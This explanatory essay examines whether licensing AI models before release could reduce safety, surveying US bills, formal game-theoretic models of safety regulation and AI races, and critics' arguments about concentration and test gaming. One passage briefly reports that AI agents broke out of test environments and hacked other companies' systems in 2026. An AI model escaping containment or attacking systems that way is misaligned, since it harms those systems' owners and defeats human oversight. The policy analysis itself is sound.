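# Could Mandatory Licensing of AI Models Before Release Make AI Less Safe?

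## What is a licence before release, and why might it make AI less safe?

A rule requiring a licence before release forbids developers to release an AI model until a public authority has approved it. Release means making the model available outside the company that built it, whether as a chatbot, a paid service inside other firms' software, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most proposals would cover only frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. American lawmakers have discussed such rules since 2023, and in December 2026 a senator introduced a bill that would create one. Supporters expect licensing to keep dangerous models away from the public. Some critics expect it to lead developers to build, keep or use less safe systems than they otherwise would.

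The idea of licensing AI models before release comes from medicine, where a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this kind of rule, called approval regulation, as one where the regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as selling a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Without the tests, the regulator's veto would only be a barrier to entry. The veto in turn makes the tests more than advice, because a firm that needs approval has a reason to test in the way the regulator wants.

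### What a licence is not

Several weaker rules resemble a licence, and people in the debate often confuse them with one. Registration only lets the government know who is building frontier models. An audit checks whether a company has followed set procedures, often over a whole year rather than for each model. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representative Lori Trahan, contained both. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would register with an under secretary, publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and undergo an independent audit every year. None of those duties requires a developer to ask permission to release a particular model.

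A notice rule requires developers to give the government information about the model itself. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to regulators, but no decision depended on the report. In voluntary testing, a developer lets government staff try a model early and can ignore what they find. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has asked Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk before release. Nobody would have to approve anything under that proposal either. Liability leaves the developer free to release a model but makes the developer pay if the model causes harm.

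Some proposals are borderline cases. The framework reviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require every frontier model to be evaluated by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends, would give the veto to the courts. Private verifiers would monitor the developer, and if they judged a model too dangerous for the public, a state or federal attorney general could ask a judge to stop the release. Another 2026 Senate proposal, which would give the government 45 days of access before release, would create only a waiting period unless someone had the power to refuse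 the release at the end.

We can sort these cases by what happens if the authority does nothing. A model that needs a licence stays inside the company, while a model that the authority can only block is released. A slow or understaffed agency therefore hurts the developer and its customers under a licence, but hurts the public under a blocking power.

### What a government can license, and how an application would run

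A government can attach a licence to the company, the data centre, the training run or the release of the finished model. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how several licences might work together. Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a frontier model there and another to release it to customers. A regulator could instead grant a single licence before development begins, with conditions that apply through to release. Or lawmakers could require only a release licence, but make it depend on how safely and securely the company had trained the model.

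Licensing the company is the strictest choice, since a firm without a licence is not allowed to build a frontier model at all. The American debate in 2026 is mostly about licensing release. Smith thinks a rule that covers only release would leave a gap, because a company could train a powerful model in a poorly secured data centre and a foreign government could steal it long before anyone applies to release it.

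Most people who propose a licence have something like a drug application in mind. In Carpenter and Ezell's account, a firm develops a molecule and tests it on animals, then on people without the disease for basic toxicity, and later on patients for safety and effect. The regulator follows these trials on roughly the same schedule as the firm. The firm then submits a huge dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, and the regulator approves or refuses the drug. After approval, the regulator can still order more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

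An AI application might follow the same pattern. A developer plans a training run above a compute threshold, the amount of computation beyond which the rule applies. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill, set the threshold at 10^26 operations for models that were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber operations. The developer notifies the authority, trains the model and tests it during training for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The tests include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer then files the results with a description of its safeguards. The authority repeats some of the tests, or has an outside evaluator do so, and approves the model, approves it on conditions, or refuses until the developer has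 fixed the problems. Smith would also require the developer to keep monitoring the model for new dangers after release.

Carpenter and Ezell show that the comparison with drugs is weak on nearly every point. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can train an AI model further or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change makes a new product. Drug regulators know most of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and have statistics on how often they occur. Nobody can yet list all the possible harms of frontier AI, let alone give them probabilities. Drug trials run in hospitals, where many people can observe them, while an AI company can test in private. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly, but they also say that better tests, new institutions or a more settled industry could supply the missing conditions.

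### The proposals and where they stand

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought licensing into American politics in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing and testing requirements for the most capable models. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a regime like the FDA's. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to regulators, and enforcement of the standards, with licensing as one option. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that included licences for advanced models. Two years later, the same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before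 deploying an advanced system, but did not make deployment depend on passing.

Interest rose sharply in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar began negotiating a bill. According to Reuters reporting summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators also debated letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By the end of September the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan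 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

A confidential draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Hashim wants stricter rules, but this is also an argument that regulation could backfire. It depends on the wording of one draft and doesn't apply to licensing in general.

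Three bills were under consideration by 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place, but only the MONITOR Act would require a full licence.

| Bill | Sponsors | Condition for release | Who tests | Status in early December 2026 |
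|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | The regulator must approve the model | Independent verification organisations | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Trahan | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations | Revised bill |

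The SAFE AI Act comes close to a licence and in some ways goes further. Its tests would cover models that a company uses only internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. None of the three bills is law, and little time is left to pass them. Schiff announced his on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

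In the meantime, developers already face a fair amount of oversight. The federal government reviews some models before release under Executive Order 14409, China has its own review rules, the EU's AI Act gives regulators powers over general-purpose models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The claim that a licence would make AI less safe therefore means less safe than it would be with this existing oversight alone.

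### The case for licensing

Supporters of licensing point to harms that nobody can undo. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, copies spread across the internet and nobody can recall them. If the model turns out to help people build a biological weapon, a lawsuit comes too late for the victims, and the damage could exceed what the company can pay. This is Smith's main reason for preferring rules that apply during training and release to rules, such as liability, that apply only after the harm. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that even a check before release comes too late for some models, because the dangerous system already exists by then.

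They also distrust companies that set their own rules. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed on social media by leaving technology firms to regulate themselves. Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use. In a September letter from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for binding government standards and independent evaluation of models before deployment, though not for a licence as such.

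Another argument for licensing concerns incentives. Politicians use it less often, but it bears more directly on the critics' claim. A regulator usually wants more proof than a firm would want for itself, so the firm tests more. A firm that expects to bring out more products will also need the regulator again. Carpenter and Ezell describe this effect in medicine, where the newest drugs earn the most, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals and has strong reasons to behave well in front of the regulator. AI companies also depend on releasing new models, and a licence could plausibly discipline them in the same way. If it did, developers would look harder for dangers, which is the opposite of what the critics predict.

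### Three criticisms

Opponents of licensing make at least three different claims: that it is useless, that it costs too much, and that it makes AI less safe. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument that licensing would be useless, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They opposed a regime in which only licensed companies may build the most advanced models. They wrote that malicious developers would simply not apply for a licence. The government could try to catch them by making data centres report customers who use a great deal of computing power, but the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same performance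 became 44 times cheaper. Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, took 384 specialised chips and 60 days to train, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that a developer could train such a model for less than $1 million. Their estimate holds at the cheaper end of the rental prices they quote, since about 553,000 chip-hours at $1.44 each come to roughly $800,000. The government would therefore have to monitor ever smaller operations, and licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

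The argument is strong against any attempt to contain a fixed level of capability permanently, but weaker against licensing whatever models are at the frontier at the time. Frontier models take far more computing power to train than Falcon did, companies that rent out data centres can notice training runs of that size, and the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs. A supporter of licensing could also accept the "few years" and argue that they are worth having if people use them to prepare defences.

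One objection to licensing is that it might work but do too much harm in other ways. Smith, who favours licensing, warns that badly drawn rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies or halt progress for no good reason. Matthew Barnett tried to quantify the harm from delay in the comments under Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). About 0.7% of people die each year, so if advanced AI could have saved them, he argued, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least that much to be worthwhile for people alive today. He was discussing a pause, but a slow licensing process would also cause delay. Barnett leaves open that a pause could make AI safer, and asks only whether it would do so by enough.

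The claim at issue here is that licensing makes AI less safe, which is much stronger than the claim that it is useless or expensive. A useless rule leaves safety unchanged, and an expensive one may still improve it. But a rule that backfires leaves people worse protected than if the government had done nothing, so even someone who cares only about safety should oppose it.

### Who says it makes AI less safe, and how

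Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the same essay that a licence would concentrate the industry, and that when thousands of applications run on one company's model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. Maxwell Tabarrok's post followed in April 2024 and drew a long exchange among people who worry about AI catastrophe. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote there that the rules the most pessimistic people want have a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either through totalitarian control or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI systems behave as intended. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, answered that supporters know regulation often misfires but want to try it anyway, because they think a world without it would be even more dangerous. But he also thought that rules built on testing and mitigation ran a high risk of being captured by industry,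 and would end up sparing the large companies that most needed restraint.

Kokotajlo's answer works against the charge that regulation *might* misfire, in the way that a risky operation can be right for a patient who will otherwise die. It does not work against the charge that a licence would do more harm than good on balance, because an operation of that kind is a bad idea however ill the patient is. To settle that, one has to look at how a licence would change what developers and users do. Critics have proposed five mechanisms:

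- Developers aim their work at the authority's test, and their results improve while the danger that the test should measure stays the same.
- Developers look less hard for dangers, or write down less of what they find, because bad news can cost them the approval.
- Older and less safe models stay in use, because they are already on the market while safer replacements wait for permission.
- Development and use move to countries, products or stages of work that the licence does not reach.
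- Developers and users take less care themselves once a public authority has declared a model fit for release.

### Less safe in what sense?

These mechanisms make different things less safe. The most obvious is the released model, which customers can use. A licence acts on it directly, and supporters of licensing are most likely to be right about this kind of safety. If the authority refuses a dangerous model, or makes the developer fix it, the models on the market get safer.

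Developers use unreleased models in their own work, including to build later models, and a licence that covers only release does not restrict this. The Centre for Future Generations points out that a model which fails its safety tests still exists inside the laboratory, where someone can steal it or release it by accident, as happened when Meta's LLaMA model got out in 2023. Refusing a licence keeps such a model off the market but does not make the company delete it, and the company may well go on using it.

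A licence can also make AI less safe by keeping people on older models for longer, even if it makes each new model safer. In an invented example, an old model causes three serious incidents per million uses and its successor causes one. Without a licence, 80% of use has moved to the successor, and the average is 1.4 incidents per million. A licence cuts the successor's rate to 0.8 but delays its release, so only 60% of use has moved and the average rises to 1.68. Someone who looked only at licensed models would see the successor's lower rate and miss the overall rise.

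Finally, "less safe" can mean that people know less about the dangers. Carpenter and Ezell observe that developers already have reasons to share little about their models and may not document some of their internal testing. A licence could greatly improve this by forcing developers to run tests and hand over the results, but it could also make it worse if they learn to avoid any test whose result might count against them. This damage is slow to appear, because a danger that nobody looked for in one model can pass unnoticed into the next.

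## When can a safety rule lower safety, according to formal models?

Economists can examine claims like the critics' before any law exists. They write down who decides what, in which order and for what reward, and then work out what each party would do if it cared only about its own payoff. These exercises are called games, which also helps to distinguish them from AI models. A game can't prove that licensing will make AI less safe, because its author chooses the assumptions, but it can show which assumptions the claim needs.

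### A weak rule on the wrong company

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, proved that a safety floor can leave a product less safe than no floor at all. Their game has a regulator and two companies. The developer builds a general-purpose model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They move in this order:

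1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level x.
4. The specialist brings it to a final safety level y, which may be higher than x but not lower.
5. Customers buy the product, and the companies divide the revenue.

Either company can walk away instead, in which case both earn nothing. Nobody breaks the rules, because the penalties are too high.

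Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r times y. Each company pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the amount, so every further improvement costs more than the last. If δ is the developer's share of the revenue, the profits are:

- Developer: δry − c₀x²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

Here c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for the developer and the specialist. We can solve the game by starting from the last move. Without a rule, the specialist adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁) to the model's safety, whatever the developer has done. The developer therefore knows that all of its safety work will count toward the final product's safety, and it brings the model to x = δr/(2c₀).

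Laufer and colleagues set r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 in their worked case. If the two companies split the revenue equally, the developer reaches 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, bringing the product to 0.50. Each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the product already reaches. The developer can now do no safety work. The specialist would like to stop at 0.25, but the law requires 0.49, and it complies because it still earns a profit of 0.0049. The developer receives half of 0.49 instead of half of 0.50, but it saves the whole cost of its safety work, so its profit rises to 0.245. The product's safety level falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

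A floor of 0.49 lowers safety only slightly from 0.50, but a floor of 0.38 would cut it by about a quarter. With an equal revenue split, the developer prefers to do nothing at any floor between 0.375 and 0.50, and the product then only just meets the floor. Below 0.375, the developer does better by carrying on as before. At 0.50 or above, the floor requires the product to be at least as safe as it was. The harmful range widens as the developer's share of the revenue grows.

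In the paper's own version, the companies also renegotiate the split once they know the floor, choosing the one that maximizes their combined profit. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue, cuts its safety work slightly to 0.245 and leaves the specialist with no profit. Final safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires for every split in which both companies get a share, so the result does not depend on these particular numbers. In another of their examples, with three specialists whose products vary in performance as well as safety, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

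The paper's other main result is much more favorable to regulation. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, the product becomes twice as safe and both companies earn more than they would without a rule. The table compares the cases, all with an equal split. The row for a floor on the developer alone comes from the same formulas.

| Rule | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
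|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both companies gain from the higher levels, but they can't rely on a simple agreement to reach them, because the specialist moves last. Once the developer has reached 0.5, the specialist earns more by adding only 0.25 than by going all the way to 1, and the developer can foresee this. The two floors work like a contract that neither company can break. Laufer and colleagues think this may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

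### What changes when the rule falls on the developer

A licence before release puts the safety floor on the developer, whose cost-cutting causes the backfire. In the game, a floor of 0.5 on the developer alone raises final safety to 0.75, because the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. The developer pays for this, and with an equal split it would choose not to build the model if the floor were above about 0.68. The backfire theorem is therefore not evidence against licensing developers, although critics could fairly use it against a weak approval rule that covered finished applications but not the underlying models.

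Laufer and colleagues find a weakness in rules that cover only the developer. When it is very costly for one company to improve both safety and performance, the developer meets the safety floor, and the specialist improves performance but adds no safety. A licensed model could then reach hospitals or banks without any further safety work by the company that knows how they will use it. This is a reason to regulate both companies, as the paper recommends.

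Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a more detailed game and found no case in which a safety rule lowered safety. One developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. Both the developer and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by collecting more data and doing more safety training. Each agency aims for a certain total amount of safety work and does whatever the developer has left undone. A minimum safety requirement for the agencies changes nothing if it is below that total and raises safety if it is above it.

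Tsoy also considers requiring a minimum amount of safety work from the developer, which is closer to a licence. This requirement never lowers the total amount of safety work, but it may not raise it either. Suppose, in invented numbers, that each agency wants 100 units of safety work and the developer provides 30, so the agency adds 70. If a rule makes the developer provide 60, the agency adds only 40 and the chatbot is as safe as before. The total rises only if the developer has to provide more than 100. A licence could therefore have no effect on safety across quite a wide range of requirements, and Tsoy warns that a very strict rule could drive the developer out of the market. Neither outcome makes the product less safe.

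Tsoy attributes the two games' different results to the earlier game's simplified costs and its lack of competition between specialists. The timing of the deal probably matters too. In Laufer's game, the companies fix the split before the developer does its safety work, so the developer keeps its share even if it does none. In Tsoy's game, they settle the price afterwards, and a specialist will pay less for a model that needs more fixing. A weak floor on specialists is therefore most likely to lower safety if they have signed a long contract or cannot tell how safe a model is when they buy it.

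Both games make the regulator's job easy. In Laufer's, safety is a number the regulator can observe. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with fines large enough to deter every breach and audits that do not themselves change a company's incentives to invest in safety. But several of the critics' mechanisms depend on audits changing what companies do. Tsoy also studies ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks, the main target of most licensing proposals. We can't conclude from either game that a real licence would avoid these problems.

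### Penalties in a race

Neither game has a second developer, although much of the worry about AI is that developers will cut corners to beat each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how this could become a race to the bottom. One company spends less on safety to move faster, its rivals do the same to keep up, and in the worst case this continues until even the winner barely benefits.

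*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models AI development as a race between two teams. In every round, each team works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money and moves the team forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is more than 1. The team that finishes first wins a large prize, but a team that has worked unsafely has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. The paper simulates a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whichever team is doing best.

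Teams in the race have a strong incentive to cut corners. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), people and AI models play a later version of the race. In any one round, unsafe work earns 2.4 and safe work earns 1.0 if the rival is being safe, and 2.0 and 0.6 if the rival is being unsafe. Unsafe work therefore earns 1.4 more in either case, and a team's only reason to work safely is the growing risk of a disaster.

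When the prize is large and the race is short, the teams as a group are better off working unsafely if the risk p is below 1 − 1/s, where s is how many times as fast unsafe work is. But individual teams keep choosing unsafe work until p reaches 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, every team works unsafely even though all would do better if nobody did, so a rule can help. Above 78%, teams work safely without a rule. Below 33%, a penalty for unsafe work makes teams give up risks that Han and colleagues think are worth taking. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

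Over-regulated teams lose the benefit of faster innovation, though they still work more safely than they would without the penalty. So this game supports the complaint that licensing might slow innovation too much, but not the claim that it would make AI less safe.

In the game, a disaster risk of up to 33% is acceptable because a disaster hurts only the team that causes it. If each disaster also harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the team, the threshold would halve to about 17%, and with larger outside harms it would fall towards zero. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, almost all of the harm would fall on outsiders.

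Han and colleagues suggest letting teams choose whether to sign a binding agreement to work safely. A team that signs and then cheats is slowed down as a penalty, while a team that refuses to sign can take risks freely. In the simulations, this preserved risk-taking where the risk was low. At intermediate risk, it also led to less unsafe work than penalizing every team that took risks, at least when the penalties were not very effective. Much of the effect comes from teams that work safely with other signatories but cut corners against anyone who refuses to sign, so refusing gains a team little. Signing is voluntary, but the results depend heavily on the penalties. When punishing a cheat took a lot of resources, some teams signed the agreement and ignored it.

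The game also leaves out how a licence would change the race. Han and colleagues point out that the winner of a vaccine race cannot collect the prize until the authorities approve the vaccine, whereas an AI developer can release its model and collect at once. A licence would make AI developers wait for approval too, so if the authority judged models accurately, a team that cut corners could finish first and still win nothing. *To regulate or not* (2019), which presents the original version of the race, comes a little closer to this because it includes a chance that the market finds out about a team's unsafe work and refuses to use its products. But that does not let us predict what an inaccurate authority would do, which is the case the critics have in mind.

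### Would fewer rivals be more careful?

A licence could affect safety by changing how many developers compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic argument that having fewer developers is safer. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster.

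The teams also dislike losing to each other. The game measures this as enmity, e, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose 0.5, for a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams each choose 0.2, for an 80% risk. Teams choose less safety in a crowded race because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from having made its own AI more dangerous.

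The result depends on what the teams know and on how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
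| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra rivals usually increase the risk, but the middle row contains an exception. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first among five. A licence that reduced the number of teams would then increase the risk, although from a low starting point.

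When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4. If licensing removed the runner-up and the lead grew to 0.4, the leader would choose 0.8. But if licensing removed only teams far behind, the leader would be no more careful. This weakens the case that licensing would make the race safer by reducing the number of teams, because the small developers far behind are the least able to afford an application.

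The model by Armstrong and colleagues also supports a better argument for licensing, which they don't spell out. If two teams know nothing about capabilities, and μ and e are both 1, requiring both teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.8 cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 20%. Both teams also expect to do better than they would without the rule, because neither loses ground to the other. No developer has to leave the race, but the minimum must apply to every serious competitor, or one that is exempt could still win by being reckless.

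The teams in this game choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up or slow down at any time. Knowledge about safety improves at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low enough and restrain themselves without government intervention if it is high enough. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects from the other, and a government might be able to move them from racing to restraint.

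The two games give opposite results on whether information about capabilities makes a race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm can gain a big lead before its rival notices and responds. Their assumption is more realistic for an industry in which companies constantly watch each other and adjust their plans.

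It also suggests one of the more plausible ways a release licence could backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, and a longer delay before deployment makes it more tempting to abandon restraint. They do not model a licence, but a slow review would add to this delay. If developers could keep building in secret while they waited for approval, each would have more reason to fear that a rival was pulling ahead. A licence that made developers disclose their internal capabilities in a form rivals could see would have the opposite effect.

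### Concentrated power and outside researchers

Some critics think that having fewer developers would itself be the danger. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argues this at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). The essay responds to that year's *Frontier AI Regulation* proposal, which covered the development of models as well as their release.

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore let the public use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while the company keeps the full model. People with the full model can retrain it, study how it works inside and use it to build better models, so they pull further ahead of everyone else. Competitors need permission to catch up, which gives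 people a strong reason to seek control of the board that grants it. He predicts that governments, criminals and rich companies will steal the models or pay to train their own, which he thought would cost about $100 million, while ordinary people and independent experts will have nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

Howard accepts that licensing would do limited harm if AI turned out to be a fairly ordinary technology. He thinks licensing is most dangerous if AI is as powerful as its supporters fear, because the few organisations with full access could then become more powerful than any state. The argument is clever because supporters of licensing can't answer it by stressing how powerful AI will be. However, they are worried about accidents, as in the game in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a developer in a hurry builds something that goes wrong and nobody misuses an AI that works.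 Howard worries mostly about people misusing AI that works very well. A licence could reduce the danger of an accident and increase the danger of misuse by a powerful few, and neither the game nor Howard's essay provides a way to weigh one against the other.

Howard's argument is weaker against a licence that covers only release, because a new company would not need permission to catch up technically. His point about open-weight models still applies, because an authority might approve a chatbot but refuse to let the developer publish the model behind it. Outside experts would then be unable to examine the full model for flaws. Howard argues that such broad scrutiny has made other software safer.

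The industry was also becoming concentrated without a licence. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame the concentration in the technology markets around AI on the failure to regulate them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that the scale of the models already concentrates development, and that the cost of complying with rules can add to it. The paper also explains that this could reduce safety, because customers who would find it hard to switch suppliers can put little pressure on the one they have, which gives it less reason to fix its problems. In Allyn (2026), *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, critics of a proposed slowdown similarly warned that it could strengthen the leading labs just as others were trying to catch up.

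Howard's own proposals could also lower safety. He would regulate high-risk uses of AI but not the development of models, and in the game of Laufer and colleagues, a weak floor on the specialist alone is the arrangement that lowers safety. He could reply that the floor should be strong, but supporters of licensing can say the same about theirs. Howard also thought there was plenty of time to wait and learn, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. That view now looks less plausible. By September 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several leading American AI firms supported slowing down so that safety research could catch up.

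The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn describes how safety research could suffer under regulation in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short stories meant as illustrations of general patterns, not predictions. In one story, a small group asks a regulator for computing power to run a harmless experiment on how AI models work inside. The regulator refuses without giving a reason, while approving huge training runs for the big AI labs and defence contractors. These large organisations have long relationships with the government, and the forms suit the kind of request they make. Nobody in the story wants to stop safety research, but the agency's procedures don't suit the people who do it.

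This could happen under a licence for computing power or training, but a licence for releasing frontier models would not limit anyone's experiments. Lawmakers could also exempt small research projects. 1a3orn expects such fixes to go wrong in the same way, citing American environmental law, whose exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones. The example is a fair warning about exemptions, but it hardly shows that one for small experiments would fail.

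Another of the stories more directly contradicts the idea that fewer rivals are safer. In it, a new law forbids anyone to train a model above a compute threshold without a licence, which rules out all the useful open-weight models. Everyone has to buy from the few big companies that remain, so their profits double and they grow even faster. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out the effect of money, because it assigns each team's capability at random. If the companies spent their extra profits on building more powerful models, the frontier could move faster with three companies than with ten, and safety research would have less time to keep up. Whether they did so would depend on how closely they were still competing. A single secure leader might take the profits and slow down, but three companies of similar strength would probably keep racing.

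## Would developers work to pass the test instead of making models safer?

In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the regulator can see exactly how safe a product is. A real licensing authority would have to rely on tests, and developers might respond to those tests in ways that do little for safety. Critics worry about two such responses. One is diverted effort, where a developer moves its safety staff from the dangers they think most serious to the ones on the regulator's list. This can happen even if every test is accurate. The other is test gaming, where a developer improves a model's test results without making the model any less dangerous, which is possible even when the regulator has picked the right danger to test for.

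### Safety staff on the wrong problem

One story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is about diverted effort. Alice works on the safety team of an AI company whose new model is waiting for approval. The model is slightly worse than the last one at recognising faces, mainly those of people with partly shaved heads, facial tattoos or heavy piercings, and the regulator won't allow its release until the company fixes this. Alice thinks the fault hardly matters. She is much more worried about the model's unexplored abilities, but the rules are out of date and the model has already passed the standard checks. Her manager tells her to work only on face recognition or lose her job.

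The story doesn't show what Alice would have done without the regulator. She had already spent two months looking for hidden dangers, a colleague had spent another month, and neither had found any. Her manager's boss had lost patience, and the company might well have moved her to a commercial project anyway.

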